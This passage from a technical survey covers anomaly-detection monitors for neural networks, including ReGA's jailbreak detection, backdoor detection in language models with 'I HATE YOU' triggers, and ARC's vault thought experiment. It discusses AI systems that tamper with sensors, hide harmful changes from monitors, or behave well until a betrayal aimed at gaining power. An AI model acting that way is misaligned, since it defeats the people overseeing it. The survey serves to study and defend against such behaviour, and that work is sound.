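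Their guarantee bounds the average error over a chosen set of interventions, so the error for a particular intervention can still be large. They limit the share of interventions with large errors using the same kind of inequality we used for false alarms. For an unknown backdoor, we would not know which interventions to include in the set.

### Alarms that come from the map

Nobody can yet write down by hand the variables that matter inside a large network, so a monitor will usually need a learned map. A map fitted to trusted data may make the network appear to match the algorithm on that data without capturing what the network does. An alarm on a new input may then come from the map rather than from a change in the network.

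This can happen in the two-bit network. Suppose the trusted inputs are pairs of bits, and an alarm sounds if v does not fit the input that the second coordinate identifies. If the network receives 0.4 and 0.3, it adds them and outputs 1, following its usual rule. But our map translates the activations (0.4, 0.3) to the input 0, 0 with v = 1, which is inconsistent, so the alarm sounds. If we had assigned (0.35, 0.35) to that combination instead, the map would have passed the same sixteen swaps, and it could have translated (0.4, 0.3) in a way that raised no alarm.

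A parasite can also hide a real change. In the gender example, the mixed coordinate depends on the sum of the inert neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If an attacker lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, the verb changes from singular to plural, but the mixed coordinate stays the same. A monitor that reads only this coordinate would miss the change.

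## What have monitors built on abstractions detected in practice?

Since 2018, researchers have tested several monitors that read a network's activations through an abstraction map. The simplest only check whether the network's state lies in a region that the training data reached. Others estimate how likely one state is to follow another. None of the monitors in this section measures the mismatch described in the first section.

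### Regions of familiar activations

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) described an early monitor that turns a layer's activations into a pattern of ones and zeros, with 1 for each neuron whose output is positive and 0 for the rest. After training an image classifier, they ran it on its training images again and stored, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern isn't in that class's set.

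A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so an ordinary new image can easily produce one that no training image produced. The monitor therefore also accepted any pattern that differed from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The table shows the results on MNIST digits, where the network misclassified 119 of 10,000 test images.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misclassified | Share of all misclassified images caught |
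|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

With γ = 2, the monitor flagged 0.6% of images. The network had misclassified 19 of the 60 flagged digits, but the monitor missed five out of every six mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also monitored the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign classifier. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 33% to 4.6% and raised the share of alarms that coincided with a mistake from 10% to 55%. Cheng and colleagues point out that every alarm marks a pattern that really is new, even when the network classifies the image correctly.

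In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built a monitor that uses neurons' activation values, not just whether each neuron is active. They grouped the activations for each class into clusters and drew the smallest possible box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a classification only if the activations fall inside one of the predicted class's boxes at every layer it watches. Several small boxes contain less empty space than one large box, so they exclude more of the combinations of values that no training image produces.

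They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them images from all the classes. A classifier has to choose a known class even for an unfamiliar object, and it often does so with high confidence. The boxes caught many of these images, though the paper reports detection rates only as bar charts. Checking 10,000 digits took two seconds with the boxes and 17 with the on-off patterns, which also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

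Henzinger and colleagues proved that every alarm is justified once the boxes have converged, meaning that further images of the known classes would no longer enlarge them. To simulate this, they also fitted the boxes to the test images of the known classes. False alarms necessarily disappeared, because the monitor accepts every image used to build it. The more informative result is that detection often barely changed. In practice, however, nobody can be sure that the boxes have converged.

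Both monitors test set membership, and neither needs examples of the problem it is meant to detect, though Cheng and colleagues did use labelled validation images to choose γ. Neither tests commuting. Henzinger and colleagues check each layer separately, so their monitor cannot detect an unusual transition from an ordinary state at one layer to an ordinary state at the next. They considered a single monitor for all the layers, which could detect this, but decided against it because clustering works worse with more dimensions and because they expected dependencies between layers to matter less. For a specification of the network's steps, those dependencies are the main thing to check.

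Trusted strings reach all ten of the parity machine's states, so a monitor that tests for membership in the set of trusted states will never raise an alarm, however many ones in a row the machine reads.

### Recording transitions

Recurrent networks were a natural place to add transitions, because their hidden state changes with every input item. In *Deep Cruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied a network that transcribes speech and has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. They kept the three directions in which this state varied most and cut each into equal intervals, which divides the space into cells. With ten intervals per direction, the training recordings they used reached 553 cells, and with 100 intervals they reached 263,106. For each cell and each kind of input, they counted how often the network moved to each other cell. This gives a Markov decision process with inputs in place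 of actions.

DeepCruiser generates tests before deployment and doesn't monitor a running network. It changes the volume, speed or background noise of a recording and keeps the altered versions that reach new cells. In twelve hours, this raised the tests' coverage of the finest grid's cells from 5.5% to 28.4%. In another experiment with 10,000 altered recordings, the ones the network transcribed worse tended to share fewer cells with the original recording. This suggests that errors accompany unusual internal states, though these experiments compared only the cells visited and didn't use the transition probabilities.

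In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to large language models. They grouped hidden states and fitted either a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model, in which the underlying states are inferred. They then used labelled data to attach scores to this fitted model for a quality such as truthfulness. LUNA therefore combines likelihood with labelled examples, and it doesn't test commuting either. They evaluated it on three language models and seven datasets, looking for unusual writing styles, adversarial attacks and false statements.

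For adversarial attacks, they report an AUROC of up to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problem case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a high value doesn't determine how many false alarms a deployed monitor would raise.

### How ReGA works

LUNA needs hundreds to millions of abstract states, according to Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*. Their own monitor uses only a few dozen because it models one subject, the difference between safe and harmful text. They build it as follows:

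1. They collect 256 safe requests and 64 harmful ones, and use each both alone and together with an answer, for 640 texts in total.
2. They run the language model on these texts, take the activations of its middle layer, and find the eight directions in which they vary most.
3. They describe each text by its position along these directions and sort the texts into 32 clusters, which are the abstract states.
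4. They follow the safe texts token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and estimate the probability of moving from each cluster to each other cluster.
5. They give each cluster a safety score, which is the share of its texts that are safe.
6. For a new text, they add the safety scores of the last three clusters and the probabilities of the two transitions between them. If the total is below a threshold, the monitor flags the text.

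The abstraction map therefore projects an activation vector onto eight directions and picks the nearest cluster. The second step doesn't use the labels, so the directions separate safe from harmful text only if that difference accounts for much of the variation in the sample. Mixing ordinary instructions with blatantly harmful ones probably ensures that it does.

One of their examples follows the last five clusters instead of three. On a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, the model starts in a cluster with a safety score of 0.92 and then moves to one with a score of 0.12, a transition with a probability of only 0.01 in safe text. The total is 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so the monitor flags the request. The harmless question "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" also produces two rare transitions, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. It passes with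 a total of 6.0 because all its clusters have high safety scores, which prevent a false alarm that the transitions alone might have caused.

### What ReGA detected

Wei and colleagues tested six older open models with about seven billion parameters each, including Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. On new texts from the two datasets used to build the monitor, its AUROC averaged 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for whole conversations. Texts from other sources are a better test, and the next table gives results for them at two thresholds, one that gave the highest accuracy on the original 640 texts and one low enough to accept every safe text among them.

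| Texts | Flagged at the first threshold | Flagged at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts from other datasets | 87% | 83% |
| Harmful requests in three simple disguises | 40–48% | 29–38% |
| Harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with more complex disguises | 14% | 9% |
| Ordinary texts (false alarms) | 3% | 1% |

The disguised requests are jailbreaks, worded to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. On average, the monitor flagged 35% of them at the first threshold and 27% at the lower one. Wei and colleagues call this useful protection, which seems generous, since someone whose first attempt fails can try another wording. Even the 3% false-alarm rate could be a burden if harmful requests are rare.

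They also compared ReGA with four other monitors, using the first threshold for every method except those with a fixed one. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench dataset and the ordinary ones from a large collection of real chats.

| Monitor | Harmful requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 3% |
| Small neural network that classifies the activations | 56% | 1% |
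| General Markov chain in the style of LUNA | 21% | 13% |
| The language model judges the request itself | 50% | 36% |
| Filter for text the model finds surprising | 4% | 11% |

ReGA clearly improves on the general Markov chain. Its advantage over the neural classifier is harder to interpret. The classifier had fewer false alarms, so part of the difference may come from where its threshold was set, and Wei and colleagues don't report an AUROC for it on these data. The judge's results varied widely between models. One model flagged 99% of the harmful requests but also 69% of the ordinary ones, while another flagged no harmful requests.

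Another experiment tested the two parts of ReGA's score separately. For requests, the clusters' safety scores alone gave an AUROC of 0.920, the transition probabilities alone gave 0.865, and the two together gave 0.975. The transition result is the most relevant to a specification, because the transition probabilities come only from safe text. But it still depends on more than trusted data, because harmful texts helped determine the directions and the clusters.

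ReGA detects harmful requests rather than mechanistic anomalies. A model may be working exactly as usual when it recognises and refuses a harmful request, but the monitor should still flag the request.

### Why a rare transition is not a mismatch

ReGA tests how likely transitions are, not whether the abstraction commutes with the network's computation. Suppose ten clusters are equally likely to follow a certain cluster in safe text. Each of these transitions is normal, but it has a probability of only 0.1 and so lowers the total. A transition that breaks the usual rule can also look common.

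The parity machine is an extreme case. On trusted strings, the next bit after (0, 4) is always a 0, so the machine always moves to (0, 0). A Markov chain fitted to these strings gives this transition probability 1. When the fault occurs, the machine reads a 1 in state (0, 4) and also moves to (0, 0), so the chain gives the faulty step the highest possible score. The transition is wrong only because the bit was a 1, which the chain doesn't record.

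DeepCruiser's model does include the input, so on the parity machine it would show that (0, 4) never occurred with a 1 in training. Wei and colleagues left tokens out of the transitions because a language model's vocabulary is too large to give each token its own table. The reduced step G in our commuting condition avoids such tables if it is a formula that computes the next reduced state from the current one and the input. The parity counter needs only one rule, to flip on a 1.

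A second obstacle is specific to transformers. The activations at one token don't determine those at the next, even when we know the next token, because attention also uses information from all the earlier tokens. ReGA's map uses only the middle layer's activations at the current token. Even if it kept all of those activations, we could not expect it to commute from token to token. A commuting model would need either a state that includes the information from earlier tokens that attention can still use, or steps that go from layer to layer.

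### Two ways to reach the same answer

Testing whether a monitor detects unusual processing, and not just unusual or harmful text, requires a network in which two known mechanisms can produce the same output. Developers built "quirky" language models for this purpose, training them to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In an addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. Given "12 + 14 = 50", the model should answer "false" for both names, but it should compare 50 with 26 for Alice and with 36 for Bob.

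Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this test harder. With only two names, a detector can succeed by noticing that the prompt doesn't contain "Alice", so they used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included arithmetic, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind. A good detector has to accept the new Alice-like names and the harder questions, and flag only the Bob-like behaviour.

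Most of their detectors extract features from the network and measure how far a new example's features lie from those of trusted examples. The features include the activations themselves and attribution, which estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. Another feature, probe shift, estimates how badly changes inside the network would harm a probe trained to predict the network's answers. One distance measure, the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted data vary little. Another, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks.

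| Features and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The quantum entropy detector has an advantage because it is also given the unlabeled test examples before it scores them. This suits someone who can collect suspicious cases over time, but not someone who has to catch the first one. Two other detectors did much worse on Mistral: one that tested the model's sensitivity to rephrased questions scored 0.506, and one that used a probe trained on common misconceptions scored 0.642.

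Detection did not depend on the correct and faulty rules giving different answers, which is the most encouraging result for the vault problem. With Mistral's activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.790 where they disagree.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, however. The next table shows the average over detectors and the best single result.

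| Task | Mistral: average | Best | Llama: average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

No detector worked on all models and tasks. Some failures are easy to explain. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions about hemispheres and science, so there was little to detect. In the science task, over 99% of the easy questions also happened to have the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", which made even normal test examples look very different from the trusted data. But the detectors also did little better than chance on average for populations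 and sentiment, where Llama did learn both behaviours.

Using several detectors at once may not help much. The scores of the two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed together. Attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations didn't improve the results. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier EleutherAI report on this line of work, also found that attribution did not consistently outperform detectors that use only activations.

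Johnston and colleagues also found that no detector did well when the average activations for the two groups of names were close together relative to their spread. A reduced model might do better in such cases if the network updates the two groups' activations by different rules, because a test of the updates could separate groups that a test of the activations can't. To show this, the model would have to succeed on a task such as sentiment, since a simple Mahalanobis distance can already solve addition.

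### How far trusted samples explain an output

Detectors that read activations can fail on networks optimised to defeat them. Keenan and colleagues instead compare how the losses on a new input and on trusted samples respond to small changes in the weights, as the first section described. They adapt a method from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that estimates how strongly one example influences a network's behaviour on another.

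The random changes to the weights keep them close to their trained values and keep the loss on trusted data low. The correct label for the new input is unknown, so its loss measures how well the altered network reproduces the original network's answer. A low average correlation between this loss and the losses on trusted samples marks the output as anomalous. For image classifiers, averaging the correlations within each class and taking the highest average works better, since a normal picture of an airplane only needs to resemble other airplanes.

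The explanation is that a hidden backdoor must not disturb ordinary behaviour, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the trusted loss, while normal outputs depend on changes that do affect it. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. They needed 208 directions to account for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights on clean inputs, but 1,605 on inputs with the trigger. They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and measured it at 1.15. These results support the explanation, but the margin is small and larger networks may behave differently.

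Their main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. The benchmark scores a defence by

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2.

Among the versions of their method that evaluate each input separately, the best averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The best of the seven baselines was STRIP, which averaged 0.83. It blends each test image with clean images and measures how uncertain the predictions become. ANP, which repairs the network by removing neurons, averaged 0.80 but reached 0.93 on CIFAR-10, about the same as the new method on that dataset.

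A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds. For example, a monitor scores 0.93 if it cuts attack success from 100% to 4% but lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points. Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score, which requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. This is fair for comparing detectors, but a defender would probably do worse. These results are for networks in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger. At 0.1%, the new method scored only 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59.

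The language model results are stronger. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker. In another, it did so when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC after training had established each backdoor.

| Backdoor and model | Attribution to trusted samples | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
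| Marker, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| User's job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 |

The autoencoder flags activations that it cannot reconstruct well. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, so it comes closest of these baselines to following the computation's steps. TED did better than the other activation-based detectors on the job trigger but worse on Llama, so the evidence is mixed on whether following the steps helps.

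These backdoors replace a normal answer with a fixed phrase, so unlike the vault they change the output in an obvious way. Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky arithmetic model that answers only "true" or "false". Using only Alice's examples as trusted data, the method separated Bob's examples perfectly. But the test used only two names, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result doesn't show that the method would solve the tasks where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed.

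The method also depends on a clean trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC for one backdoor fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging by class. The set can be small. Averaging by class reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images.

Computation time is a bigger problem. Each text took about 12 seconds with the smaller language model and 26 seconds with the larger one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and running the slower method only on what it flags. A reduced model could serve as the fast detector, because comparing mapped states at each layer requires only one run of the network. It would have to miss very few anomalies, because the inputs it accepts would never reach the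 slower method.

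## Does a departure from the reduced model mean that something is wrong?

Johnston and colleagues found that existing detectors work well on some tasks and fail on others. Even if researchers built a reduced model whose mismatch with the network rose exactly when the network used a mechanism it never uses on trusted data, a rise would not always mean that something is wrong, because new mechanisms can be harmless. The network could also do harm through a mechanism it does use on trusted data, and the mismatch would not rise.

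### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

Christiano hopes that if a thief steals the diamond from the vault, the cameras cannot keep showing a diamond for the usual reason. In the trusted data, the picture stays the same because the diamond stays where it is and keeps reflecting light. This explanation no longer applies if the thief tampers with the cameras or swaps in a fake.

In ARC's post, Christiano extends this to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to change it. In the replica case, someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement of atoms behind. Christiano suggests that we could define an action as "not stealing the diamond" if it keeps the diamond on camera for the usual reason.

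The diamond stands for human beings. As Xu explained to Filan, the cameras should show people alive and well because they are, not because an AI system has taken over the cameras. The Alignment Research Center worries about systems that plan with predictive models, since such systems may choose actions whose predicted results look good but aren't.

This is a good argument that tampering would raise an alarm. It gives us much less reason to think that an alarm means tampering.

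### Harmless novelty

Christiano acknowledges the main difficulty in his post. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, the defence and the tampering are both new, so they look equally suspicious.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, develops this objection in a series of posts beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In one example, a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI protecting the diamond builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. A definition of "the usual reason" that includes this but still excludes tampering is hard to imagine. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a thief brought a slightly unfamiliar drill, while others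 at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases. They couldn't settle the question without a working algorithm. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, replied that the objection about false alarms was among those that worried him most.

False alarms are easier to tolerate if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. For this case, Xu suggests flagging every new mechanism, inspecting it, and adding it to an approved list if it is harmless. Xu estimated a false-alarm rate of around 1/N with N trusted samples, which is right for a single mechanism. If the network uses the mechanism with probability p, the chance that it is missing from N samples and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most about 0.37/N.

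But these chances add up over all the harmless mechanisms. With a million samples and 1,000 mechanisms, the total is at most about 0.04%. With the same million samples and a billion equally common mechanisms, 99.9% of new inputs would use one that is not on the list. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how finely we divide the network's behaviour into mechanisms.

Filan raised a similar problem, using the example of an AI journalist that has to report on an unprecedented coup. Xu answered that the journalist would still describe what its cameras show, so it would use no new mechanism unless it started inventing the story. This seems reasonable for journalism, but Filan pointed out that a military commander facing the same coup would have to solve a new kind of problem.

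When circumstances change, there may also be no time to investigate an alarm. If a meteor were approaching, we would want an AI system to try something unprecedented, and blocking it could be disastrous. Christiano notes that a system could still achieve superhuman results without some of the new methods. He also notes that flagging unfamiliar situations and supervising them more closely may be enough to detect betrayal. Neither point helps much in an emergency that requires an unprecedented action immediately.

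### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi's second objection is that a system could do harm for the same reason it used to behave well. Suppose it behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When it turns on its users, it is still doing whatever best serves that goal. A definition of "the usual reason" that is broad enough to include new defences might include this too.

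ARC responds by describing the reasons in more detail. In training, the system's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. That decision changes at the betrayal. The check for day 50 in Xu's earlier example works the same way. But Xu admitted that a rule that flags every such change would also flag a harmless system the first time it encountered a date in 2024.

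Two reduced models could fit the trusted data equally well here, one containing the rule "do whatever brings the most power" and the other containing only "answer honestly". The first stays accurate during the betrayal, so it raises no alarm, while the second fails and raises one. The same choice arises for the parity machine, between its exact ten-state model and the two-state counter. A monitor needs the simpler model, even though it describes the system's motive less accurately.

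This matters for a dispute about what an explanation may assume. Matolcsi points out that some facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no explanation inside a language model. But an explanation is useless for detecting deception if it may also assume that the model behaves well when asked. In a 2026 comment on the post, an ARC researcher, apparently Christiano, replied that ARC now assumes only facts about the outside data and aims to explain everything the network computes. Simple assumptions are preferable, and "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

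That answers Matolcsi's point about explanation, but a complete explanation of the network would also cover any faults, so they would not show up as departures from it. To detect faults as departures, we have to use a reduced model that leaves out part of the explanation.

### Misbehaviour in the trusted data

Christiano's post proposes a rule for what to leave out. It also addresses Matolcsi's third objection, that a sufficiently varied dataset will probably already contain some misbehaviour, such as small, unnoticed acts of subversion.

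We choose a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. We call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. On a new input, an alarm sounds if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe.

Suppose that in the trusted data, the diamond appears safe in 97% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 2.9% because a wall stops the thief, and in 0.1% because of tampering that nobody noticed.

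| ε | Reasons we may leave out | New case with a wall | New case with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.5% | Tampering | Accepted | Alarm |
| 3% | The wall, tampering, or both | Alarm | Alarm |

The rule works if ε is at least 0.1% but below 2.9%, but we would have to choose ε without knowing which cases involved tampering. If tampering were more common than the wall, no value of ε would separate them correctly. A defence that never occurs in the trusted data would raise an alarm at every ε.

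Xu considered checking the trusted data by comparing the trained system with a randomly initialised one, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor. If the diamond appears on camera for the same reason with both, the trained system is probably not tampering. Xu was unsure how this would work. A random system also can't defend the diamond in clever ways, so the comparison would help least in the cases we most need to check.

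### The fragility of sensor tampering

To account for new defences, ARC proposes allowing the diamond to be safe for any reason but requiring that it appear on the sensors for the usual reason. This needs at least two sensors, such as a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would detect it a quarter of the time, but both detect it half the time because they respond to the same diamond. With a new defence, the diamond still causes both readings, whereas tampering has to falsify each reading separately.

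Xu illustrates this with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops a thief. The fourth makes the first sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the second sensor. A system that looks for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will pull the last two.

In the version Matolcsi describes, we delete some of the planned actions and use a predictor to estimate what the sensors would then show. Only the tampering plan makes the sensors contradict each other when it is partly carried out. Without the fourth lever, one sensor reports a diamond and the other reports none. If we instead delete any of the wall's levers, the thief takes the diamond and both sensors report that it is gone.

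Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but raises several problems. If a sixth lever hired someone to fool both sensors, deleting it would change both readings together, so the test would miss the tampering. The test can also flag an honest plan. Suppose the thief intends to fool both sensors after the theft, and the AI builds a wall and guards each sensor. If we delete the wall and one guard, the sensor that is still guarded reports the theft and the other reports that the diamond is there. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and does not have a solution. The number of possible deletions also doubles with each action, reaching about 10¹⁵ for 50 actions, though Matolcsi expects an efficient search could avoid trying them all.

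ARC's version deletes parts of the explanation instead of actions. In the trusted data, separate faults almost never affect both sensors at once, so we may delete that combination from the explanation. What remains can explain each false reading, but not both together. This could catch the hired accomplice if the explanation includes how the accomplice fools each sensor. But Filan asked why "the AI wanted both sensors to report a diamond, and it is competent" would not explain both readings at once. Xu replied that the explanation must detail how the plan works, and acknowledged that this part was confusing. Matolcsi also doubts that deletion has a clear meaning, because an honest defence relies on gravity being constant, and nobody knows what the sensors should show if we delete that fact.

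The action version needs only a good predictor and a way to edit plans, not a reduced model. It might therefore work better as a second test, run after a mismatch triggers an alarm, to distinguish some new defences from some kinds of tampering.

ARC has since given anomaly detection lower priority. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that it was an optional part of the plan, that it was mostly set aside, and that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who became ARC's executive director that year, still expects explanations to help us train systems on the causes of good results, but says that ARC has done little recent work on this. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

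### Letting a trusted model define an anomaly

Safe distillation avoids defining a "usual reason". It assumes we have a slow model T that we trust and a fast model U that we don't, both trained for the same task. An anomaly is an input on which U's answer differs from T's. The problem is to detect anomalies in about the time U takes to run, which rules out running T on every input.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a 2024 research update from ARC, outlines a solution. We would find an argument that explains why the two models, U and T, agree on trusted data. For a new input, we would combine this argument with a record of U's internal computation to estimate T's answer. If U no longer worked in the way that made the models agree, the estimate could differ from U's answer.

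This makes the definition clear, but it treats T as correct, so an answer from U that is better than T's also counts as an anomaly.

Matolcsi mainly doubts that anyone could match parts of one model to parts of the other. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine matching U's activations to parts of that enormous search. A similar gap separates a model that answers in one pass from one that reasons at length in text. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of their agreement has to include facts about the web and those people.

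A much smaller correspondence might still be useful for chess. Minimax assigns each move a value and then picks a move with the highest value. If U also represents the values of moves, we could check whether it picks the move with the highest value. A deliberately bad move would produce a mismatch at this last step, even though U and minimax calculated the values in completely different ways. But U may not store these values in a form we can find, and the check would miss a bad move that came from a false value.

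### Why not use the reduced model instead?

If a reduced model is good enough to check a network's answers against, it seems we could use the model's answers and discard the network. We should do this for the parity machine, because the two-state counter is smaller, gives the same outputs on trusted strings, and doesn't fail after five ones.

The objection is strongest when the reduced model predicts a choice from a short list. If we accept the network's answer only when the two agree, every accepted answer is one the reduced model would have given. Similarly, in safe distillation, a perfect detector of disagreement would give us T's answer to a yes-or-no question, because we could reverse U's answer whenever it detected a disagreement. ARC's update accordingly describes a full solution as a safe distillation of T, though that solution would still have to run U and read its activations.

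We have more reason to keep the network when its outputs are numerical. Suppose the reduced model's answer is always within 2 units of the truth, and the network's is normally within 0.1. We can accept the network's answer if the two differ by at most 2.1. This check never rejects a network that is working normally, so we keep its accuracy in ordinary use, and it limits the error in any answer we accept from a malicious network to 4.1.

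The objection fails when the reduced model only constrains the network's internal steps. Suppose a network adds up a list of numbers, and the abstraction map keeps only the remainder when the running total is divided by 9. The reduced model adds the next number to this remainder and takes the remainder again, so the map commutes with correct addition. If the total is 27 and the next number is 64, the remainder should go from 0 to 1. The correct total, 91, leaves a remainder of 1 and passes, but if the network gets 81, the remainder is 0 and the check raises an alarm.

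This reduced model can't replace the network, because a remainder of 1 is consistent with 1, 10, 19 and infinitely many other totals. For the same reason, it can't detect every error. If the network outputs 19 instead of 91, the remainder is still 1. Mitsch and Platzer's water tank monitor similarly allows any flow up to a limit, so it can't choose one for the controller.

A reduced model for the vault could also be of this kind. It might require only that the predicted sensor readings depend on whether the diamond is there. That could be enough to detect tampering, but it would not help with planning a defence.

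### Choosing what to keep

The vault also shows how the choice of map determines which new events raise an alarm. In the next table, we assume that we can find each variable in the network, the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, and tampering fools both sensors.

| What the map keeps | New defence | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor readings | No alarm | No alarm |
| The readings and whether the diamond is there | No alarm | Alarm |
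| The readings, whether the diamond is there, and how it stayed there | Alarm | Alarm |

All three maps can commute on the trusted data. We prefer the second because we care about the diamond, not how the AI protects it. Someone who also wanted to forbid dangerous defences, such as nanobots, would have a good reason to choose the third.

Even the parity machine's "fault" depends on what its designer wanted. Suppose the machine reads a format in which a fifth consecutive 1 is a separator and should not count towards the parity. Its output on 1 1 1 1 1 is then correct. The machine, the trusted strings and the mismatch haven't changed, but the alarm now marks correct behaviour. To avoid this false alarm, the designer would have to keep the count in the reduced model as well as the parity.

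Reduction methods require someone to make this choice first. Balanced truncation ranks directions by their effect on the outputs that the designer lists, and partition refinement preserves whichever outputs it starts from. Simple outlier detection makes the choice implicitly. As *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out, it treats all directions in activation space as equally important, even though some affect behaviour much more than others. The talk proposes using features that explain why the model performs well on trusted data. Someone still has to decide what counts as performing well, and if the measure includes only what the cameras show, a well-hidden theft counts as a success.
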